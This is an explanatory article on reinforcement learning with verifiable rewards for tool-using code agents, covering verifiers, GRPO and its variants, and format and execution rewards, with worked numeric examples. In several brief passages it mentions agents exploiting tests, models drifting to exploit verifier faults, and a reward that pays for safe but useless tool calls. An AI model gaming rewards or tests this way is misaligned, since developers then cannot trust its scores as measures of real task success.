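# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tool-using code agents: what it changes in tool calls, code execution and final answers, and what the reward curve shows

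## How a code agent attempts a task and how the attempt is scored

A tool-using code agent is a language model that can run the code it writes. A program scans the model's text for code, runs it, inserts the output into the text and lets the model continue. People use these agents to answer questions that need exact computation and, increasingly, to fix bugs in large software projects.

Developers often train code agents using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task several times. A program called the verifier scores each attempt by comparing its answer with a key or by running tests, and an update rule then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Neither people nor trained models judge the attempts. The reward curve plots the average score against training steps, and it rises when training is working.

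The score may rise because the model has become better at the tasks. It may also rise because the model has learned to write its code and answers in a form that the surrounding programs can read. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what happens during an attempt.

### Interpreter agents and repository agents

An interpreter agent answers a self-contained question and can call a Python interpreter while working on it. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained such agents from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open mathematics models. They used 28,740 competition problems, after removing proofs and questions whose answers a program could not check unambiguously. By default, the model could run code only once per problem.

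A repository agent works on a whole software project. It receives a description of a bug or missing feature and a copy of the project's code, then opens files, runs commands and makes edits over many turns. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon scores these attempts. When the agent stops, the training program collects its edits as a patch, applies the patch to a separate copy of the original environment, and runs the project's tests there. The test results determine the reward, since there is no short answer to compare with a key.

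The tasks mostly come from real repairs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team builds them. The team starts with a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that refers to a reported issue and that the maintainers accepted. An automated pipeline separates the fix from the accompanying tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and builds a container with a script that returns pass or fail. The script must fail when the tests are present without the fix and pass when both are present. If it doesn't, another agent tries to repair it.

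Reinforcement learning is much harder on repository tasks. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. A simple string comparison can grade a mathematics answer, whereas every repository task needs its own running environment, and an agent may never succeed at a hard task, which leaves nothing to reinforce. The paper's starting model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, and 22.4% after training that included hints from a stronger model. Success is less rare now, even for a far smaller model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) started from Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 41.8% of the same benchmark, and reinforcement learning alone raised that to 56.4% with about 6,000 training examples. The comparison is rough because the two projects gave their models different tools and instructions.

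The attempts also differ in length. Li and colleagues allowed one call, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its own models, gives the agent up to 200 turns per issue. The loop is the same in both cases, and *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains both kinds of agent in one software framework.

### One attempt from prompt to score

A small question illustrates the loop: "How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5?" There are 142 multiples of 7 in that range, and 28 of them are also multiples of 5, so the correct answer in the verifier's key is 142 - 28 = 114.

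A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It consists of the model's text, its tool calls, the tool outputs and the final answer. It begins with a prompt containing the question and some instructions. Li and colleagues prompt the model to combine reasoning with programs and to "put your final answer within `\boxed{}`". The `\boxed{}` command is normally used in typesetting to draw a frame around a result, and in this field it marks the final answer.

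The model then writes some reasoning, perhaps that it will count the numbers directly, and after that a tool call. A tool call is a marked block of output that a parser reads and passes to a tool. In JSON, a common notation for structured data, it could look like this:

```json
{"name": "python", "arguments": {"code": "print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1001) if n % 7 == 0 and n % 5 != 0))"}}
```

The first field names the tool and the second holds its input, here one line of Python. Some agents don't use JSON. The models of Li and colleagues write a block of Python between fence marks, and in *ReTool* (2025), a similar project, the code goes between an opening and a closing tag. When ReTool's closing tag appears, generation pauses and the parser extracts the code.

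The code runs in the sandbox, an isolated environment. Li and colleagues first tried a faster interpreter without this isolation but dropped it because a crash in the model's code could have damaged the whole training process. In the example, the sandbox returns 114. The training program inserts this output into the text, and the model continues writing from there.

When code fails, the model usually gets the error message. Li and colleagues return it hoping the model will learn to repair its code, but they keep only the last line, such as a message that the variable `a` is not defined, and drop the long trace above it. Large outputs also need trimming. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) keeps only the last 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

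A repository agent also needs a sandbox that keeps its state between calls. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxes in which edited files, installed packages and running services persist, so that later commands act on the results of earlier ones.

Jiang and colleagues write the whole rollout as a sequence

τ = (a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁, aₙ)

in which each a is a stretch of text from the model and each o is what a tool returned. The last stretch, aₙ, has no tool output after it, because it contains the final answer. How large n may become is partly a question of cost. For Li and colleagues an average training step took 118 seconds without tool calls, 237 with one call per rollout and 288 with two. Once a rollout reaches its limit, their system ignores any further code, and the model has to finish in plain text.

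In the example the model ends with:

```latex
\boxed{114}
```

Next, the verifier's answer extractor searches the text for the box and takes out its content, and the verifier compares this with the answer key. Li and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a match and -1 for anything else.

The update uses this reward together with those of other rollouts of the same question (16 per question in this case). The usual update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others in its group. The update skips tokens from the sandbox because the model did not write them. Li and colleagues found that skipping these tokens made training much more stable.

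In this default set-up, the reward depends only on the final answer. A rollout that guesses 114 gets the same reward as one that counts correctly, and clean code adds nothing to the reward.

### Where form alone can cost the reward

The parser, the interpreter and the answer extractor can each reject the model's output because of its form before the reward is computed.

If the model leaves out the last brace of the JSON call above, the parser cannot read the call and nothing runs, even though the Python inside is still right. The *call validity rate* is the share of attempted tool calls that the parser accepts. It is easy to log in the framework of Jiang and colleagues, where every tool's parser returns the code it found and a flag for whether the call was valid. Someone still has to decide whether a garbled fragment counts as an attempted call, and a model that stops calling tools altogether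 has no invalid calls. Li and colleagues separately measure how often the model turns to the tool by reporting the share of responses that contain any code.

A call that parses can still fail in the interpreter because of a missing bracket in the Python, an undefined variable or a loop that exceeds the time limit. The *execution rate* is the share of accepted calls that run without an error or timeout. Li and colleagues track nearly the same measure as "pass ratio". The execution rate doesn't measure correctness. If the model writes `n % 5 == 0` where it needed `n % 5 != 0`, the program runs without an error but prints the wrong answer, 28. The rate is harder to interpret for repository agents, because a command that ends in an error may be what the agent needed, for instance when it runs a test to reproduce the bug.

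Finally, the model may end with "So there are 114 such integers" and no box. A human grader would accept this, but an extractor that looks only for the box finds nothing, and the rollout gets the same -1 as a wrong answer. The *extraction rate* is the share of rollouts in which the extractor finds an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how models often ignored the required answer format on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its evaluation script therefore looks for the answer in three ways. Compared with a script that accepts one format, this sometimes raised the same model's reported score by up to 10 points.

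Repository agents submit a patch instead of a boxed answer. In Yan and colleagues' system, the grader tries to apply the patch and, if that fails, undoes some edits that came with the task environment and tries again. A patch that still does not apply scores zero, even if the idea behind it is good.

These failures affect the score differently. After a rejected call or a crash, the model can often try again or work out 142 - 28 without the tool, so a low execution rate is compatible with a good score. But a rollout that ends without an extractable answer can't earn the reward, so the extraction rate is a ceiling on the share of rollouts that can. Suppose 70 of 100 rollouts of the example question clearly arrive at 114, but only 50 of those put it in a box. The score is 50%. If training only teaches the model to use the box, the score rises to 70% while the number of rollouts that solve the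 problem stays at 70.

The call validity and execution rates are percentages of calls, while the extraction rate is a percentage of rollouts, each of which may contain dozens of calls. Multiplying the call validity rate by the execution rate gives the share of attempted calls that ran. If both rates are 90%, that share is 81%.

### Where RLVR came from and who uses it

The name comes from *Tulu 3*, in November 2024. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores a model's output with a second model that has learned from human preferences. *Tulu 3* put a simple function in place of that second model:

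v(x, y) = α if the output y is a correct response to the prompt x, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10. The training data came to about 30,000 prompts: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The models used no tools, and the update rule was PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion model stayed at 93.5%.

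RLVR was in use before it had that name, and *Tulu 3* itself presents it as a simplified form of earlier methods, including reinforcement learning with feedback from running code. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists among earlier work CodeRL, a 2022 system that rewarded programs according to unit tests, although it combined the tests with a learned critic.

RLVR became widely known after the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model of January 2025, used it at large scale. In June 2025, Da and colleagues called it the de facto method for improving reasoning. By September, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) described it as a leading approach for mathematics and code, though the paper criticizes how people measure its results. Part of RLVR's appeal is practical. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check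 the response to every prompt, so the developers did not have to train a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the learning signal.

In 2026 the method is routine for code agents. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports using verifiable rewards for tool execution. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on both programming-contest problems and repository issues, and its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. According to the Qwen team, repository tasks have become a major source of synthetic training data for coding, and researchers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for these tasks, even though agents also find ways to exploit the tests. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks at Amazon. Huang and colleagues report about 3 million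 sandboxes a day in one unit of DeepSeek's system, though that figure includes evaluation and work other than coding.

Much less is public about the largest runs. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says in general terms that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI partly credits "big bets" on reinforcement learning for the model's abilities. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full training details.

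Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap with their own experiments. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, at 100,000 GPU-hours, and cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. They call the methodology still "more art than science" and warn that relying on large-scale experiments for progress sidelines most academic researchers. So most detailed measurements of tool calls, execution and answers come from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or function calling. A change seen in a 7-billion-parameter model that makes one Python call per problem may look quite different in a repository agent that takes 200 turns.

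## How GRPO turns a group of scores into an update

GRPO uses the verifier's scores to update the model's parameters. It makes text from rollouts that score above the average for their task more probable, and text from those that score below it less probable.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced GRPO as a version of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward the rest of the rollout will earn. The value model is typically about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO drops the value model. Instead, the language model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of those attempts replaces the prediction.

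### The objective, term by term

For one task with G rollouts, GRPO adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ ]

where yᵢ is the i-th rollout, |yᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t runs over those tokens. Training averages J over all the tasks in a batch.

Researchers choose the group size G. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and many later projects use 8 or 16. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO often needs more samples per prompt than other methods because the value of each rollout depends entirely on the other rollouts in its group.

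Aᵢ is the advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A rollout that scores above its group's mean has a positive advantage Aᵢ. Every token in a rollout gets the same Aᵢ.

ρᵢₜ is a probability ratio. It divides the probability that the current model gives to token t by the probability that the model gave it when it generated the rollout. The ratio starts at 1, and at 1.1 the token has become 10% more probable. Because the objective multiplies ρ by the advantage, increasing J means raising ρ in above-average rollouts and lowering it in below-average ones.

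Clipping limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move the model based on a few rollouts. With ε = 0.2, a token in an above-average rollout stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a below-average rollout stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. Clipping matters in set-ups like that of *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that makes 16 updates per batch.

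The last term is the KL penalty. Dᵢₜ estimates how far the model has moved from a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from:

Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to the token. D is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If the current model has doubled a token's probability, D is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, so the penalty in that case is about 0.008, which is small next to advantages of around 1. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PPO usually mixes this penalty into the reward before computing advantages. GRPO keeps it separate, so the advantages reflect only the scores.

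### Why tool output stays out of the sum

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) sums its objective over the tokens of the model's reasoning and code and leaves out the tokens returned by tools, a practice called masking.

The update changes each token's probability through the ratio ρ, which makes sense only for tokens the model chose. When the sandbox prints 114, the interpreter chose that output. If the sum included it, a successful rollout would make the model more likely to write "114" itself at that point, training it to imitate an interpreter instead of using one. An unsuccessful rollout would make correct output less probable. Avoiding these effects probably explains much of the extra stability that Li and colleagues saw with masking.

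The length |yᵢ| must also exclude these tokens. Otherwise, a long printout would shrink the weight of every token the model wrote. The output still affects the update indirectly, because the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the earlier problem of counting the integers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The right answer is 114, so the verifier gives 1 for a boxed 114 and 0 for anything else.

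| What the model does | Boxed answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in Python and gets 114 | 114 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Works out 142 - 28 by hand | 114 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Makes a call that crashes on an undefined variable, then works out 142 - 28 by hand | 114 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Counts in Python, gets 114 and ends with a plain sentence | none | 0 | −0.77 |
| Writes `n % 5 == 0` in place of `n % 5 != 0` | 28 | 0 | −0.77 |
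| Forgets the condition about 5 | 142 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Subtracts 29 instead of 28 by hand | 113 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Omits a brace, so the call never runs, and guesses | 120 | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The variance is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.484. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. (This uses the population standard deviation. With the sample version, which divides by 7 instead of 8, the values would be +1.21 and −0.72.)

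Rewards of 1 and −1, which Li and colleagues use, would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. The advantages depend on which rollouts score higher than others. Adding rewards for format or execution changes that ordering, and therefore what the model learns.

The crashed call has an advantage of +1.29 because the model recovered and boxed the right number. The update makes the whole rollout more probable, including the line with the undefined variable. The rollout that counted correctly but omitted the box has an advantage of −0.77, so the update makes its correct code and reasoning less probable. If the answer extractor had accepted its unboxed answer, four of the eight rollouts would have been right, and the format decision would have changed the weight of all eight, with advantages of +1 for the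 right ones and −1 for the rest.

These pushes partly cancel. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the first update from a group, before clipping and the KL penalty play any part, equals

σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and s₋ is the corresponding average for the wrong rollouts. Anything equally common in both cancels out of the update.

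Adding up the advantages in the table for each behavior gives a rough estimate of the net push it receives, ignoring differences in length. The correct counting code appears in one rewarded and one unrewarded rollout, for a net push of 1.29 − 0.77 = +0.52. Boxing an answer appears in three rewarded and four unrewarded rollouts, for a net push of +0.77. The undefined variable appears only in a rewarded rollout, so its net push is +1.29. In this group, the update therefore reinforces the crash more than the correct counting code.

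One group is a small sample, but training uses thousands. If crashes precede wrong answers more often than right ones, the combined updates will make crashes less likely. But if the model recovers from crashes easily, training does little to discourage them, so some training recipes favor successes without failed calls.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation so that the formula doesn't divide zero by zero. Such a group takes as much compute to generate as any other, but it contributes only the KL penalty to the update.

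How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts agree with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that all eight rollouts get the same score is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 66% for a task it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. That share falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. Larger groups cannot reduce it to zero, because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them.

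Very hard tasks therefore waste computation until the model happens to succeed. A single success among eight rollouts has a large advantage, +2.65, but when the success rate is 5%, two groups in three contain no success. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a task needs 69 rollouts for the average update to reach 95% of its value in a very large group, while a task with a 50% success rate needs 11. Running 69 long rollouts for every bug is impractical, which is part of the reason repository agents are hard to train from a weak starting model.

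Very easy tasks cause a different problem. In the *DAPO* run, the share of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept rising, so each batch held fewer useful groups. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that easy problems supply most of the early updates, while the model's outputs become less varied and it may lose some of its capacity to learn from harder problems later. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B's performance on programming problems leveled off early, and training on 81,000 real problems instead of 25,000 did not bring a proportional gain. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems, many of them easier or harder variants of one another, helped more on most of their coding measures.

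A common precaution is to filter the tasks beforehand. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, a paper on tool use, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed problems that their starting model solved in all four attempts and problems that a much larger model failed four times.

### One number for a whole rollout

Even when a group has mixed results, GRPO applies each rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, whatever that token contributed. In the example, those tokens are a few lines of reasoning and one line of Python. But a repository agent might take 200 turns. If the tests pass at the end, the update also makes every unnecessary search and failed edit more probable. If the tests fail because of one bad edit, 199 reasonable turns become less probable too. Working out which step deserves the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

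*DeepSeekMath* scored each reasoning step with a learned reward model, and this worked better than scoring only the outcome. However, it reintroduces the learned reward model that verifiable rewards were supposed to replace. Two later methods for tool-using agents keep the verifier and get more detailed information from other sources.

**AXPO retries the tool call.** Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a family of models that reason about text and images, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models could run Python, search the web, enlarge part of an image, or answer without a tool. Under ordinary GRPO with groups of eight, only about 27% of rollouts contained a tool call at the start of training, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout.

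On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every rollout that used one was wrong. Rollouts without tools all failed on only about 25% of questions. When all the tool-using rollouts fail, the tool-call tokens get a negative advantage if another rollout in the group succeeds, and zero if none does. Kang and colleagues conclude that GRPO under-trains the tool call.

Part of the gap between 40% and 25% may arise because a typical group held two or three rollouts with tools and five or six without. Even at the same success rate, two attempts are more likely to all fail than six. So the comparison does not show that using a tool is riskier than thinking. Whatever the cause, nothing on those questions makes a tool call more probable.

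The AXPO method resamples failed tool calls. When all the tool-using rollouts in a group are wrong, it keeps the reasoning up to the marker that opens the call and has the model write the rest four more times. It starts with the calls in which the model had the least confidence, and it caps the additional rollouts at 25% of the normal number. The four new endings form their own group for computing advantages. The shared reasoning before the call gets a reward of 1 if any of the four succeeds, so good reasoning is no longer penalized for a badly written call. Resampling can only help if the same reasoning can lead to different calls. It mostly does, since 16 new calls from the same starting point fell into about three distinct kinds on average.

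Over nine benchmarks, AXPO raised the average accuracy of the 8-billion model from 60.5% with GRPO to 62.3%, with smaller gains for the smaller models. On four of these benchmarks Kang and colleagues also compared it with simpler remedies:

| Training method (8-billion model) | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9% |
| GRPO with twice as many rollouts | 52.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for tool calls | 50.8% |
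| GRPO with a penalty on tool use | 46.0% |
| AXPO | 53.9% |

The comparison with doubled rollouts is the most informative because it suggests that where the extra attempts start matters more than how many there are. The share of rollouts with tool calls also rose by 28 percentage points during AXPO training. The result is less impressive for code agents than the averages suggest, because most of the gain came from questions about fine detail in images, where enlarging the picture helps. The gain was 0.6 points on the mathematical benchmarks, where Python is the natural tool.

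**GTPO scores each turn.** Ding and colleagues kept ordinary rollouts and changed the rewards. They first gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a cold start (supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 example rollouts), then trained it on mathematics with a Python tool. Their GRPO baseline gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the whole rollout has no format error, so a rollout with a correct answer loses that reward if it contains a single malformed call.

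GTPO gives each turn its own reward. A turn with a malformed tool call gets −0.1, as does a first turn with no tool call. The last turn gets 1 if the answer is right. For each turn, GTPO then adds up the rewards from that turn onward, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for every turn of delay, and compares the sum with those of the other rollouts at the same turn.

A rollout that makes a malformed call, then a working one, and then gives the right answer earns rewards of −0.1, 0 and 1. Its discounted sum from the first turn is −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71, compared with 0.81 for a clean rollout of the same length. The sums are equal from the second turn on, so the penalty affects only the turn that contained the mistake.

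This wouldn't help with the crashed call in the group of eight. The call counts as well formed because its JSON was valid and only the Python failed. The rollout with the crash and the one with the successful count each consist of one call followed by an answer, so both have the same sum at the first turn, 0.9.

GTPO also gives wrong rollouts partial credit, up to 0.5, based on how closely their code resembles that of correct rollouts in the group. This would help the rollout that omitted the box, but it would also help the one with `n % 5 == 0`, because the comparison measures only textual similarity and that code differs from the correct line by a single character. If the whole group is wrong, there is no correct code to compare with.

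GTPO averaged 51.26% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 49.78% for GRPO. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, the difference is about half a problem. In a separate test on two benchmarks, turn-level rewards alone raised the average from 43.86% to 46.18%. Adding discounting lowered it to 45.29%, and adding partial credit then raised it to 46.86%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from no longer letting one malformed call cancel the credit for a correct answer. This changes what the reward measures as much as how the update assigns credit.

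The share of rollouts containing code reached nearly 98% with GTPO but leveled off around 85% with GRPO. More code did not always mean better answers. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the GTPO model scored 89.8%, lower than the 93.8% the original model scored without any tool.

### Common changes to the formula

Few current projects use the 2024 GRPO formula unchanged. Most of the common changes come from two March 2025 papers, *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and each addresses a specific flaw.

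Several papers drop the **KL penalty**. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty made sense when a learned model supplied the rewards. Such a model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so letting the language model drift away from that text was risky. A rule that checks answers has no such limitation, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a mathematics agent with tools, leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration, and so do Ding and colleagues. Kang and colleagues keep a very small one, with β = 0.001. The case for removing the penalty is weaker if the verifier has faults that the model could drift toward exploiting.

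**A higher upper clip.** In early experiments for *DAPO*, the model's rollouts for a given task soon became nearly identical, which left little to compare. *DAPO* attributes this partly to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower one could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. The change matters for an agent that seldom uses its tool. If the token that opens a tool call has probability 1% and every batch raises it to the limit, it takes about 22 batches to reach 50% with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

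*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by the standard deviation σ and uses Rᵢ − μ as the advantage. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts get the same score, because σ is small there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also describes GRPO as giving the most weight to these tasks.

That is true of single rollouts, but misleading about the group as a whole. In a group with seven successes, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65. But by Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of the group's update is proportional to σ under GRPO, which divides by σ, and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't, if the contrast between right and wrong rollouts is equally strong across groups. An evenly split group has the most influence under both methods. A seven-to-one group has 66% of that influence under GRPO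 and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO depends on how much one cares about hard tasks. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 tasks, each reduced to a single adjustable success rate. GRPO brought the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. A real model shares its parameters between tasks, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Sancaktar and colleagues omit both the division and the KL penalty when training for code generation.

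GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length. Each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer is therefore penalized a tenth as much as it would be in a 200-token one, so the update does less to discourage long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. Growing length during training is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more deeply. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which weights every token equally and gives long rollouts more influence than GRPO does.

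**Dynamic sampling.** *DAPO* also discards groups in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong, and generates more until mixed groups fill the batch. This restores the number of useful tasks per update but requires more rollouts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the added computation as a drawback. *DAPO* argues that the slowest rollouts determine the waiting time anyway, and reports that its run reached the same accuracy sooner. The extra rollouts may be a bigger problem for repository agents, which need a sandbox for each one.

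*DAPO* adds its changes one after another to the training of Qwen2.5-32B, a model without tools. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 36% when the update ignored rollouts that had hit the length limit, then to 38% with the higher clip, 41% with a gradual penalty for excessive length, 42% with the new length treatment and 50% with dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but it was added last and might have added less on its own. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) still uses DAPO as its baseline, without the length penalty.

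A reward curve that averages only the groups kept by dynamic sampling can stay flat while the model improves, because a task drops out of the batch when the model solves it every time and comes in when the model solves it for the first time. The average over all generated rollouts, including the discarded ones, still tracks the success rate on the sampled tasks.

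## What happens when format and execution are rewarded directly

When only the final answer is rewarded, the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong rollouts, even if some came closer than others. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards that don't require solving the task. A format reward is given for following the required structure, such as putting the reasoning, tool call and answer in the right order. A tool-call match compares the model's calls with those in an answer key. An execution penalty lowers the total when code fails to run, and a tool-use bonus raises it when the model calls a tool at all. The training program usually adds these terms to the reward for a correct answer and passes the sum to GRPO.

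*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines several such rewards to train agents that check scientific claims against tables and charts. A right answer adds 1 and a well-formed response adds up to 0.1. The first malformed call subtracts 0.02, the first call that fails to execute subtracts 0.03, and later failures subtract half as much. Although these amounts are small compared with the reward for the answer, GRPO can turn them into some of the largest advantages in a batch.

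### Two reward formulas

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models for function calling, where the model receives a request and a list of tools and has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. Each of the 4,000 training examples comes with the correct calls, so the verifier can grade a call without running it. The reward is

R = R_format + R_correct, with R_correct = 6 × M/S − 3

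R_format is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. M measures how well the model's calls match the key, and S is the highest possible match. M is the sum of three scores:

- the overlap in tool names (the names that both sides share, divided by all the names that either side uses);
- the same overlap in parameter names, added up over the calls in the key;
- the number of parameter values that are exactly right.

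Suppose the answer key contains `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="celsius")` and the model writes `get_weather(city="Paris", units="celsius")`. The tool name earns 1 point. The two calls share one of three distinct parameter names, which earns 1/3, and the value "Paris" earns 1. The match is 2.33 out of 4. R_correct runs from −3, for a call with nothing right, to 3, so this match gives 0.5. The format reward adds 1, for a total of 1.5 out of a possible 4.

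On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of such tasks, this training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 19.4% to 46.2%, the 3B version from 33.0% to 53.0%, and the 7B version from 42.0% to 58.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples brought the same three models to 40.7%, 42.0% and 36.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both methods reached about 44%.

Partial credit mattered most for the smallest model. When Qian and colleagues rewarded correctness only if the whole set of calls matched the answer key exactly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, compared with 46.2% with partial credit. The 3-billion-parameter model lost less than two points.

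They also shrank the correctness reward to a range of −1 to 1, which tripled the relative weight of format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 39.5%. Its accuracy on tests that compare calls with an answer key barely changed (78.6%, against 78.0% before), but when none of the available tools fitted a request, it recognized this only 16% of the time, down from 56%. The 3-billion-parameter model lost about one point overall. All of these runs included some format reward, so they don't show whether the models needed one.

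Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Tool Is Enough*, made that kind of comparison for tool execution. Their agent, RepoNavigator, gets a bug report and a starting point in a software project, and has to name the functions that need changing. Its only tool jumps to the place where the project defines a given symbol, such as a function name. The reward is

R = 0.5 × 2|P ∩ K| / (|P| + |K|) + 0.5 × C

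where P is the set of functions the agent names, K is the set that the real fix changed, and C is the share of tool calls that succeed. A call fails if its format is wrong, if the symbol doesn't exist, or if the tool stops unexpectedly.

Suppose the real fix changed two functions, and the agent names one of them and one wrong function. The first fraction is then 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If six of the agent's eight calls succeeded, C is 0.75 and the reward is 0.625. An agent that makes only successful calls and finds nothing still gets 0.5, which seems to encourage safe, useless calls.

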